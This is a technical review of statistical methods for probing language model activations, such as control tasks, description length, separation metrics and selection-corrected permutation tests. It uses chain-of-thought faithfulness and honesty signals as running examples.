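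When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can raise $\mathcal{V}$-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, but in a form that a reader cannot use. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. "Faithfulness emerges in late layers" can then be defined as the claim that, for the family of linear probes, $I_\mathcal{V}(h_\ell \to Y)$ is higher at late $\ell$ than at early $\ell$. The theory does not require this increase, and a layer can also make information harder to read.

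*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information to measure what a representation adds about a label beyond some other variable. If the label is faithfulness and the other variable is whether the answer was correct, the measure captures what the activations add about faithfulness for an observer who already knows whether the answer was correct.

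Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. For linear predictors, their proof requires a limit on the size of the weights, because without one a probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels in the sample.

### 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 300 labelled texts and stores one activation for each from Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per dimension and an offset. Requiring it to output exactly +1 for each faithful text and −1 for each unfaithful one gives 300 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, these equations have a solution for any set of labels, including labels from coin flips. The solutions fill a space of 3,797 dimensions, and probes that give identical outputs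 on the training texts can differ on every other text.

Thomas Cover published the general result in 1965. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the number of ways of labelling them that a linear classifier with an offset can separate is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

With $N = 300$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the sum includes every nonzero term and equals $2^{299}$, so the formula gives $2^{300}$, the number of possible labellings. A classifier in this space can separate every labelling of up to 4,097 points and half the labellings of 8,194 points.

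A probe would therefore separate the training examples perfectly at every layer, for any property and even for meaningless labels. The 613 texts in Llama's hint-induced set are also far too few for separation to be informative. Separation becomes informative when the activations have few dimensions. If the researcher first reduces them to 20 dimensions without looking at the labels, a classifier can separate fewer than one in $10^{59}$ of the possible labellings of 300 points.

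Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced their activations in this way. At layer 32 of Llama-3-8B, a probe with 20 parameters still detected ambition 73% of the time, and one with 80 parameters did so 88% of the time. The probes had not seen the test texts before, so they were not merely memorizing examples.

Testing on new examples is essential, but accuracy on a small test set is noisy. If the researcher holds out 60 of the 300 texts, a probe that has learned nothing will still score 60% or more about 8% of the time. Trying dozens of layers makes it more likely that at least one probe will score that high by chance.

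### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a good score on new examples may reflect something the probe learned by itself. Because words recur, a probe can memorize their labels in the training set and apply them to the test set. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a standard corpus of English in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorizing the one for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

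Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on tags assigned to words at random, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it gained 0.1 points on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorize. One pattern in its mistakes was consistent with this. It tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which Hewitt and Liang suspect came from combining the final "s" with signs that the word was a name. With the hidden layer cut to 10 units, the MLP probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points.

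Shuffling labels across examples, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, is a weaker control than assigning each word a random tag, because a probe that memorizes the tags can succeed on new sentences. Accuracy dropped to about 50% with shuffled labels, but they tested on the original labels. Random training labels can't predict those, so any probe would fail, however much it could memorize. Shuffling can catch a leak between training and test data.

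Hewitt and Liang also found that the control can change which layer looks best. These are the scores of the linear probe, in percent:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the first layer is more accurate but less selective than a probe on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, and that the probe there relies on it more.

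In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's weights as well as on what a probe can learn by itself. Instead of attaching a classifier, they trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that made GPT-2 output the tag directly. On the control task's random tags, the prefix method scored 74.5% and a linear probe scored 48.8%, which makes the prefix method look like the better memorizer. But when they reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, the prefix method fell to 7.7% on the random tags and the linear probe to 35.8%.

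On a model with random weights, the prefix method scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8%. By this baseline, the prefix method learns the least by itself, which is the opposite of the control task's result. Li and colleagues say they don't fully know why the method does so badly on a random model and so well on a trained one.

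The objection matters for claims about depth, since selectivity can rise from layer to layer merely because word identity becomes harder to decode. From ELMo's first layer to its second, selectivity rose by 5.4 points while accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6, so the whole rise came from lower accuracy on the control task. A paper that plots selectivity by layer should therefore also plot accuracy on the real and control tasks.

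Pimentel and colleagues reject limiting the complexity of probes. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding it, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Their baseline replaces each BERT vector with a fixed embedding of the word. BERT gave a higher estimate than this baseline for part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and it held at most 12% more information about grammatical relations. Their argument is sound for estimating how much information is present. But the claim that a model encodes a property linearly in its late layers is about whether a linear probe can extract that property, so a limit on the probe is part of the definition.

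### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, recast probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total message length must also account for the probe, since Bob doesn't have it.

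*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists two standard ways to compute this cost for neural networks. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on that block. She uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and the process repeats:

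$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of step $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels.

Suppose Alice sends 300 balanced yes-or-no labels in blocks of 30, 30, 60 and 180. The first block takes 30 bits. If the probe learns quickly, the later blocks might take 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 bits per label, for a total of $30 + 27 + 42 + 90 = 189$ bits. If the probe learns nothing until it has 120 examples and then does equally well on the last block, the total is $30 + 30 + 60 + 90 = 210$ bits. The last block takes 90 bits in both cases, so only the total shows that the labels were easier to learn in the first case.

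Voita and Titov used the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang in their experiments with ELMo. On the word embeddings below the first layer, an MLP probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, whereas the first layer consistently had the shorter description length (96 kilobits against 115).

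The second layer had scored higher on selectivity. Part-of-speech tagging is a well-defined task with close to a million labelled words, yet these measures rank two layers differently on how well they encode it. For a concept as contested as faithfulness, tested on a few hundred texts, a peak that appears under only one measure is weak evidence.

### Models with random weights

Probing a model with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture, the input and the probe rather than training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced every weight above them with random matrices. In one set of experiments, part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the random first layer and 97.8% on the trained one. The random layer therefore achieved about two-thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. The gap between the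 two layers was larger in description length, at 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one.

Probes did equally well on the random model's first and second layers. In the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, however, performance improved with depth. Researchers therefore can't assume how a random baseline will change with depth and need to measure it at every layer of the architecture they are studying.

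Researchers who compare a trained model with a random one also have to choose what to randomize. Li and colleagues reset the embeddings along with everything else, and their linear probe's score fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, a much larger drop than Voita and Titov saw when they kept the trained embeddings. The models and probes also differed, but trained embeddings carry a lot of information about words and probably explain part of the gap. Keeping them is the stricter test of whether the layers above contribute anything. Comparison with a random model can't establish whether a trained model's late layers make every signal easier to read. Testing that requires planting a known signal.

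### Control labels for position in a chain-of-thought

In a chain-of-thought, a token's position can be as useful a shortcut for a probe as word identity, and Mehrafarin and Konstas designed controls for it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks and stored the activation at each token of the written reasoning. They then copied each activation into a second run, where the model was prompted to answer directly, and labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They kept all the activations from one question on the same side of the split. At layer 29 of Llama's 32, linear probes predicted the label with a mean AUROC of 0.836.

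Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained further probes on two kinds of artificial label:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can predict it only by recognizing the position. The mean AUROC was 0.615.
- The within-position control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but chance decides which questions recover. The mean AUROC was 0.552.

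The within-position control better estimates what position contributes because it uses the real success rates. A probe using position alone scores about 0.05 above chance, while the real probe scores 0.34 above chance. The origin control mainly measures how well a probe can learn an arbitrary rule about position. On one task, causal judgement, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

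Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe uses the question as a shortcut. Shuffling labels across questions breaks any link between a question's difficulty and its labels. If nearly every activation from an easy question recovers the answer, a probe that detects easy questions will beat both controls. A probe given only the question, like the one in the hint experiments, would test for this. The study also provides little evidence about depth. Mehrafarin and Konstas probed only layers 27, 29 and 31 of Llama, because copying every activation takes a lot of compute. The AUROC at those layers was 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838.

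Their labels mark whether an activation carries a usable answer, not whether the reasoning is faithful, but the within-position design would transfer. With human labels of faithfulness, the known shortcut is correctness. A researcher could shuffle the labels separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones, which keeps the share of unfaithful texts in each group but removes any other relation between labels and texts. Correctness alone predicts the human labels moderately well, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could do so too. Only the amount by which a probe trained on the real labels outperforms it would be evidence about faithfulness.

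## Separation metrics and when they disagree with probes

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how far apart two classes lie, so researchers also compute separation metrics directly from the activations, without training a classifier. These metrics take little compute and can keep changing after probe accuracy has reached its maximum. But most of them don't capture some information that a probe can use, so separation may peak at a different layer from probe accuracy.

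### Seven metrics

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean activation vectors, or centroids, of classes A and B at one layer, and let $\Delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, averaged over the two classes, describes how examples spread around their own class mean in each direction. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances of all dimensions.

| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
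|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ | The spread within each class |
| Spread-normalised distance | $S = \lVert\Delta\rVert / \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$ | Whether the spread lies along $\Delta$ or across it |
| Fisher's ratio, trace form | $F = \mathrm{tr}\,S_B / \mathrm{tr}\,S_W$ | The direction of the spread |
| Cohen's $d$ along a direction $w$ | $d_w = w\cdot\Delta / \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$ | Every direction other than $w$ |
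| Mahalanobis distance | $D = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$ | Differences between the covariances of the two classes |
| Silhouette score | average of $(b_i - a_i)/\max(a_i, b_i)$ | Which dimensions the distances come from |
| Cosine similarity of the means | $\mu_A\cdot\mu_B / (\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert)$ | The spread, and the lengths of the means |

In Fisher's ratio, $S_B$ is the scatter of the class means around the overall mean, and $S_W$ is the scatter of the examples around their class means. For two classes of equal size, $F = S^2/4$, so $F$ and $S$ peak at the same layer. Fisher's original criterion is proportional to the square of Cohen's $d$, which measures the gap between the class means and the spread within the classes along the same line. The trace form instead adds up the spread in every direction, including directions a classifier would not use.

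The Mahalanobis distance $D$ is the largest Cohen's $d$ along any direction. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Cohen's $d$ along the mean difference can be much smaller than the Mahalanobis distance, for example when a probe can subtract one coordinate from another to cancel their shared noise. Suppose two coordinates share noise of variance 1, the first also carries a class difference of 1, and the second also has independent error of variance 0.01. Along the mean difference, $d$ is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 10.

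The silhouette score compares each example's average distance to the other members of its class with its average distance to the members of the other class. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the classes overlap. It uses Euclidean distance, so the dimensions with the most variance affect it the most.

### Equal separation, unequal decodability

Suppose two Gaussian classes in two dimensions have means that differ by $(1, 0)$. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, and their variances add up to 2. At one layer the variances are 0.02 and 1.98, so the classes are narrow in the direction that separates them. At another layer the variances are 1.98 and 0.02.

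| | Variances (0.02, 1.98) | Variances (1.98, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 1 | 1 |
| Spread-normalised distance | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fisher's ratio, trace form | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Silhouette score | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Cohen's $d$ along the mean difference | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Best linear AUROC | about 1 | about 0.69 |

The first three metrics don't distinguish the two layers, although a linear probe is almost perfect at one and poor at the other. The silhouette score ranks the layers correctly, but its value of 0.2 would usually suggest that the classes overlap heavily, even though a straight line separates them almost completely.

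### Activations that grow with depth

If a layer multiplied every activation by 20, the centroid distance would grow twentyfold and the AUROC would stay the same. Similarly, residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth in many models. Later modules rescale their input before using it, so the extra length doesn't by itself make a signal easier for the model to read.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, used centroid distance to study how models represent the correctness of their own solutions. For each solution, they subtracted the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at its end. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get two centroids per layer. The distance between the centroids rose with depth and typically peaked in the final layers, which they took as evidence of stronger correctness signals there.

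They did not divide the distance by the spread or report accuracy for each layer, so growth in the activations could produce the same curve. They also projected the differences onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the classes overlapped in shallow layers and formed compact clusters in the last ones. This is some additional evidence, but PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so a probe could still separate the classes in shallow layers along a direction that PCA discards.

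Correctness can be decoded from at least some of these activations. CLUE labels a new solution correct if its activations are closer, on average over all layers, to the centroid of correct solutions than to the centroid of incorrect ones. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 45.0% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions were correct, and CLUE labeled 80.9% of all its solutions accurately. For a 4-billion-parameter model, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%, but labeling every solution correct would have been 79.2% accurate. Neither result shows which layers correctness can be decoded from, and averaging raw distances gives more weight to layers whose activations have larger norms.

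### A few dominant dimensions

Dividing the distance between classes by the within-class spread cancels uniform growth, because both increase by the same factor. But when a few dimensions hold most of the variance, they determine the spread whether or not they are related to the concept.

In the two-dimensional example, if a later layer shrinks the variance of the second coordinate from 1.98 to 0.02 and leaves the variance of the first at 0.02, the spread-normalised distance rises from 0.71 to 5. The best probe gains almost nothing because it was already nearly perfect. The distance can also rise while the best probe gets worse. If the variances change from (0.02, 1.98) to (1.5, 0.02), the distance rises from 0.71 to 0.81, but the best AUROC falls from about 1 to 0.72.

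Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computes the spread-normalised distance at every layer of 35 models, for seven concepts such as credibility and negation. In an August 2026 correction to the May original, Henry acknowledges that this score is not guaranteed to rise and fall with linear separability, and that two layers with equal scores can differ in how well the best possible classifier could do. Henry attributes this to a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate the spread in residual streams, but doesn't measure how much they dominate it.

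*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares the activations of two copies of each of five models, one trained on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. In one layer, 1% of the dimensions held 99.9% of the activations' energy. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions share the variance, fell to 1.06 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B but never dropped below 93.9 in Gemma-2-9B. At layer 2 of Llama, any metric that divides by total variance depends almost entirely on a single direction.

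### A shared component

Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the gap between the classes and their spread unchanged, but it changes the cosine similarity of the class means. If the means are $(0.5, 10)$ and $(-0.5, 10)$, their cosine similarity is 0.995. If the shared coordinate shrinks from 10 to 1, the similarity falls to 0.6. In a plot of cosine similarity by layer, the classes would appear to move apart, although a probe would do equally well at every layer.

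Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) encountered this problem in *From Encoding to Generation*, which studies how Llama-3.2-3B represents emotions. They gave the model 400 descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions and averaged the activations over the tokens of each description. The emotions' mean vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 at every layer, but a probe could identify the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions, against 10% by chance. Bollepally and colleagues attribute the similarity to a large component that all the descriptions share, and they did not use raw cosine as their main measure of separation.

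Subtracting the overall mean removes the shared component. *Emotion2Skill* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) classified texts into 27 emotions by comparing each activation with a vector for each emotion. At layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 29.6% with plain class means as the vectors and 37.2% with the overall mean subtracted first. The result still depends on which examples go into the overall mean. If the classes differ in size, that mean lies closer to the larger class, so the cosine changes with the class balance.

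### Cross-validated and whitened distances

A finite sample also makes classes look further apart than they are. Random error moves each estimated mean away from the true one, and squaring the distance turns errors in every direction into a positive amount. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent examples, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A}{n_A} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}{n_B}$$

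where the hat marks an estimate from the sample. If two classes have the same distribution and 150 examples each, the spread-normalised distance comes out at about 0.12 instead of 0. With 20 examples each, it is about 0.32. The bias in the raw distance grows with the spread, so a small study could see centroid distance rise with depth even if the labels meant nothing.

Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher splits the examples into two halves, computes the mean difference in each, and takes the dot product $\hat\Delta_1 \cdot \hat\Delta_2$. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and the expected value is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. When the classes don't differ, the estimate varies around zero and is sometimes negative. Near-duplicate texts have to stay in the same half to keep the errors independent, just as they have to stay on the same side of a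 probe's train-test split.

Whitening deals with the scale and direction of the spread. It transforms the activations so that the within-class variance is the same in every direction, after which the ordinary distance between the means equals the Mahalanobis distance. That distance doesn't change if a layer stretches, rotates or rescales the activations by any invertible linear map, so neither uniform growth nor a dominant dimension can raise it. Combining whitening with cross-validation gives

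$$\hat D^2 = \hat\Delta_1^\top\, \hat\Sigma_1^{-1}\, \hat\Delta_2$$

with the covariance estimated from the first half alone. In the two-dimensional example, its value would be close to 50 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second, given enough data.

This estimate is closely related to a probe. The vector $\hat\Sigma_1^{-1}\hat\Delta_1$ contains the weights that linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, would learn from the first half. Its product with $\hat\Delta_2$ is the gap between that classifier's average scores for the two classes in the second half. A researcher who corrects a separation metric for all these problems has therefore trained a linear probe and measured this gap on new examples.

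Estimating the covariance is the hard part. Three hundred texts give a covariance matrix of rank at most 298, so in 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse. Henry gives this as the reason for not using the Mahalanobis distance. The usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

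Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. At $\lambda = 1$, the matrix treats every direction alike, and the Mahalanobis distance becomes $\sqrt{d}\,S$, the spread-normalised distance times a constant. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how close the result is to each metric. A layer curve can depend on $\lambda$, so a paper that reports such a curve should state how $\lambda$ was chosen.

### Peaks at different layers

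In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, Fisher's ratio rose from 0.0278 at the embeddings to a maximum of 0.0862 at layer 13, while cross-validation selected layer 11 for the probe. This two-layer difference is minor because probe accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17. Both measures place emotion in the middle of the network.

The size of the separation metric is a worse guide to decodability than the layer where it peaks. Even at the peak, the scatter between emotions was less than a tenth of the scatter within them, yet the probe did far better than chance. At the layer that cross-validation selected, a classifier that assigned each text to the nearest class mean was right 52.1% of the time, 11.5 points below the probe and slightly below a classifier that used only word frequencies (54.6%). The probe used information in the activations that neither the class means nor the word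 frequencies captured.

Lin and colleagues found a larger disagreement when they compared Fisher's ratio with classification accuracy at seven layers of Qwen3-8B. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of a text's emotion labels, so chance accuracy is 8.2%.

| Layer | Fisher's ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.52 | 21.7% |
| 22 | 1.21 | 30.5% |
| 24 | 2.08 | 37.2% |

Both measures peak at layer 24, but they rank layers 20 and 22 in opposite orders. Lin and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic that can't replace validation accuracy. They show that it should work when all classes have the same covariance, equal in every direction, because it is then proportional to the average squared Mahalanobis distance between classes. That average can still mislead when there are many classes, because one emotion far from the other 26 raises the ratio without making those 26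 easier to distinguish. This may partly explain the result at layer 20.

The separation metric and the probe peak furthest apart in Zolfaghari's study. In Gemma-2-9B, a version of Fisher's ratio peaked at 767.28 at layer 42, the model's last, while the study lists layer 3 as the best for the probe. The probe's AUROC first reached 1.000 at layer 3, and no later layer could beat that, so the listing doesn't mean that the probe got worse with depth. For Gaussian classes, a Mahalanobis distance of 5 already gives an AUROC of 0.9998, so the classes can move much further apart without visibly changing the probe's score. A paper would call this signal early if it relied on the probe and late if it relied on the ratio.

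Zolfaghari tested whether the additional separation matters by adding random noise to the activations of the models trained on wrong answers and scoring the probe again. At the highest noise level, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.610 in early layers, 0.998 in middle layers and 1.000 in late layers, so the late signal was more robust. But the noise had the same absolute size at every depth, and growth in the activations alone would make the noise matter less in late layers. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC stayed at 1.000 in all three groups, so the test couldn't distinguish its early layers from its late ones.

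A large separation can also reflect something narrower than the concept. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe separated these copies with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more from layer 1. The direction that separated them had little overlap with the honesty direction, but removing it made the honesty probe less confident, raising its log-loss by 4% to 23%. The honesty direction's AUROC also fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of the same questions. Much of the separation between the first two fine-tuned copies therefore depended on the wording of the training questions.

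### Curves with several peaks

A separation curve may have several peaks, leaving no single one to compare with the probe. Henry measured each concept with 250 pairs of contrasting texts and found an average of 2.20 distinct regions of high separation per concept per model. For causation in OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the curve has a small peak at layer 1, a large one at layer 4 and another at layer 23. A researcher could therefore call the concept early or late, depending on whether they looked only at the highest point or only at the second half of the network.

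The two main peaks of a curve don't seem to reflect the same signal. Across 34 curves with several peaks, the average cosine similarity between the mean-difference directions at the shallow and deep peaks was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry leaves open whether the model has two representations of the concept or one that gradually rotates.

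The number of peaks also depends on the detection threshold. In GPT-2-XL, Henry found seven regions across the seven concepts when a peak had to stand out by 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten when 0.5% was enough. Henry argues that the extra regions are real because removing the mean-difference direction there usually reduces separation in later layers. Henry admits that this test is partly circular, since removing the direction makes the gap between the class means zero at that layer by construction. Only the effect on later layers is informative.

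The corrected version withdraws several of the original findings:

- The first version reported that concepts appear in a similar order of depth in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In the corrected analysis the median is 0.05, which is not significant.
- The first version described the change between shallow and deep peaks as an abrupt transition. Henry withdrew this after a companion study found that changes in direction don't reliably coincide with the dips between peaks.
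- The first version counted one of its seven predictions as supported and another as partly supported. The corrected version confirms none of them, though Henry's companion study, which covers 17 concepts, rates three as partly supported.

The order of concepts is sensitive to how each concept's main peak is chosen. The figure of 0.05 comes from choosing the peak with the highest composite score, which combines the peak's height above its surroundings, its width and how concentrated the activations are in one direction. Choosing the tallest peak instead gives a median of 0.43. Henry reports the less favourable figure as the main result because the composite score is the paper's own definition. After Henry rebuilt a dataset that had contained fewer pairs than stated, the peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL also moved, from the middle third of the network (layer 29 of 48) to almost the end (layer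 45).

A curve's clear peak need not be the best layer for reading the concept. In another companion study, Henry compared probe directions from the separation peak with directions from a layer just past the region around it. The later layer gave a more precise probe in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model (69%). A control matched for depth suggested that most of this advantage came from probing deeper in the network, regardless of where separation peaked.

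## Deciding whether a signal appears late

A layer curve has one score for each layer, and a claim that a signal appears late reduces those scores to a depth. Researchers use at least five summaries:

- The onset is the first layer where the score reaches a fixed threshold, such as an accuracy of 0.6.
- The gain per layer is the rise in the score from the layer below, and the layer with the largest gain marks the steepest part of the curve.
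- The plateau is the range of layers where the score stays within a chosen distance of its maximum.
- The peak is the layer with the highest score.
- The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by the score $a_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no property has these accuracies in a 32-layer model:

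| Layer | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10–27 | 28 | 29–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The five summaries give five different layers:

| Summary | Layer |
|---|---|
| Onset, with a threshold of 0.6 | 4 |
| Largest gain | 9 |
| Start of the plateau, within 0.02 of the maximum | 10 |
| Centre of mass | 17.5 |
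| Peak | 28 |

Accuracy is flat from layer 10 onward, so the peak at layer 28 is not late emergence. Reporting only the peak would wrongly place this property near the end of the network. The probe at layer 28 beats its neighbours by 0.01, which is three texts in a test set of 300. The probes at layers 10 and 28 might disagree on 15 texts, with layer 28 right on nine and layer 10 right on six. If the layers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 61% of the time.

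The largest gain also depends on what the researcher plots. Palit and colleagues use the average raw probe score, which can grow with depth just because the activations grow. In Gemma-2-2B, their score for reasoning fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. A large gain after such a dip could be a recovery rather than the signal's first appearance.

When the weights are raw accuracies, the centre of mass changes little with how late a signal appears. For example, a curve that stays at 0.55 through layer 24 and is 0.90 from layer 25 on is clearly late, but its centre of mass is 18.1, against 17.5 for the curve above. Chance accuracy adds the same weight at every layer, which pulls both centres toward the middle. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy moves the centre to 24.1 for the late curve and 19.0 for the curve above.

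*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports centres of mass without this subtraction. Diera and Scherp probed Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B for four relations between words, such as antonymy (happy and sad), and added unrelated pairs as a fifth class. The centre of mass was near the middle of the network for every relation in every model. The formula gives this result for any nearly flat curve, and their curves were fairly flat, with average accuracy across the layers only 0.02 to 0.09 below the peak. The peaks moved between relations and models with no consistent order, and had wide confidence intervals. This supports their conclusion that no particular layers are responsible for these relations, but it is much weaker support for the statement in their abstract that the signals peak in the middle layers.

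### The cost of searching over layers

The peak is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high even when the labels mean nothing. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative test examples has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

With 72 examples in each class, the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.048, so an AUROC above 0.58 at a layer chosen in advance would be significant at the 5% level. But if a researcher tries 32 layers with independent errors, at least one will exceed 0.58 by chance about 81% of the time. The best score will average about 0.60 by chance, and would have to exceed about 0.64 to be significant.

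The errors are correlated across layers, because each layer's residual stream contains most of what the previous layer's did. Neighbouring probes often make the same mistakes, so 32 layers give fewer than 32 independent chances of a high score by luck. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score would fall from 0.60 to about 0.545. In real models the correlation varies with the distance between layers, so the correction has no simple formula. The search may also include token positions, regularization strengths and types of probe, each of which adds chances to find a high score.

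### A permutation test that repeats the search

A selection-corrected permutation test measures the cost of the search directly:

1. Train and score a probe at every layer with the real labels, and record the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts. If correctness is a known shortcut, shuffle separately among right and wrong answers.
3. Train and score a probe at every layer with the shuffled labels, repeating every choice that was made with the real ones, such as the regularization strength. Record the highest score, $T_b$.
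4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example $B = 999$.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the share of runs, counting the real one, that did at least as well as the real labels:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once. This preserves the correlation between layers, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate it. Comparing $T$ with shuffled scores from the best layer alone would not account for the search across layers and would make the p-value too small.

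The test takes a lot of compute. With 32 layers, five cross-validation folds and 999 shuffles, a researcher has to train about 160,000 probes. Projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions makes this faster, but the p-value then applies to probes on the projected activations.

The correction matters for the Llama probe that Angdembay and colleagues trained on right answers, with only 26 unfaithful texts. Its best layer had an AUROC of 0.759, but the selection-corrected test gave $p = 0.19$, meaning that the best layer did at least as well in nearly one in five runs with shuffled labels. The test used a more conservative projection than the probe that scored 0.759, so a matching test might have given a lower p-value.

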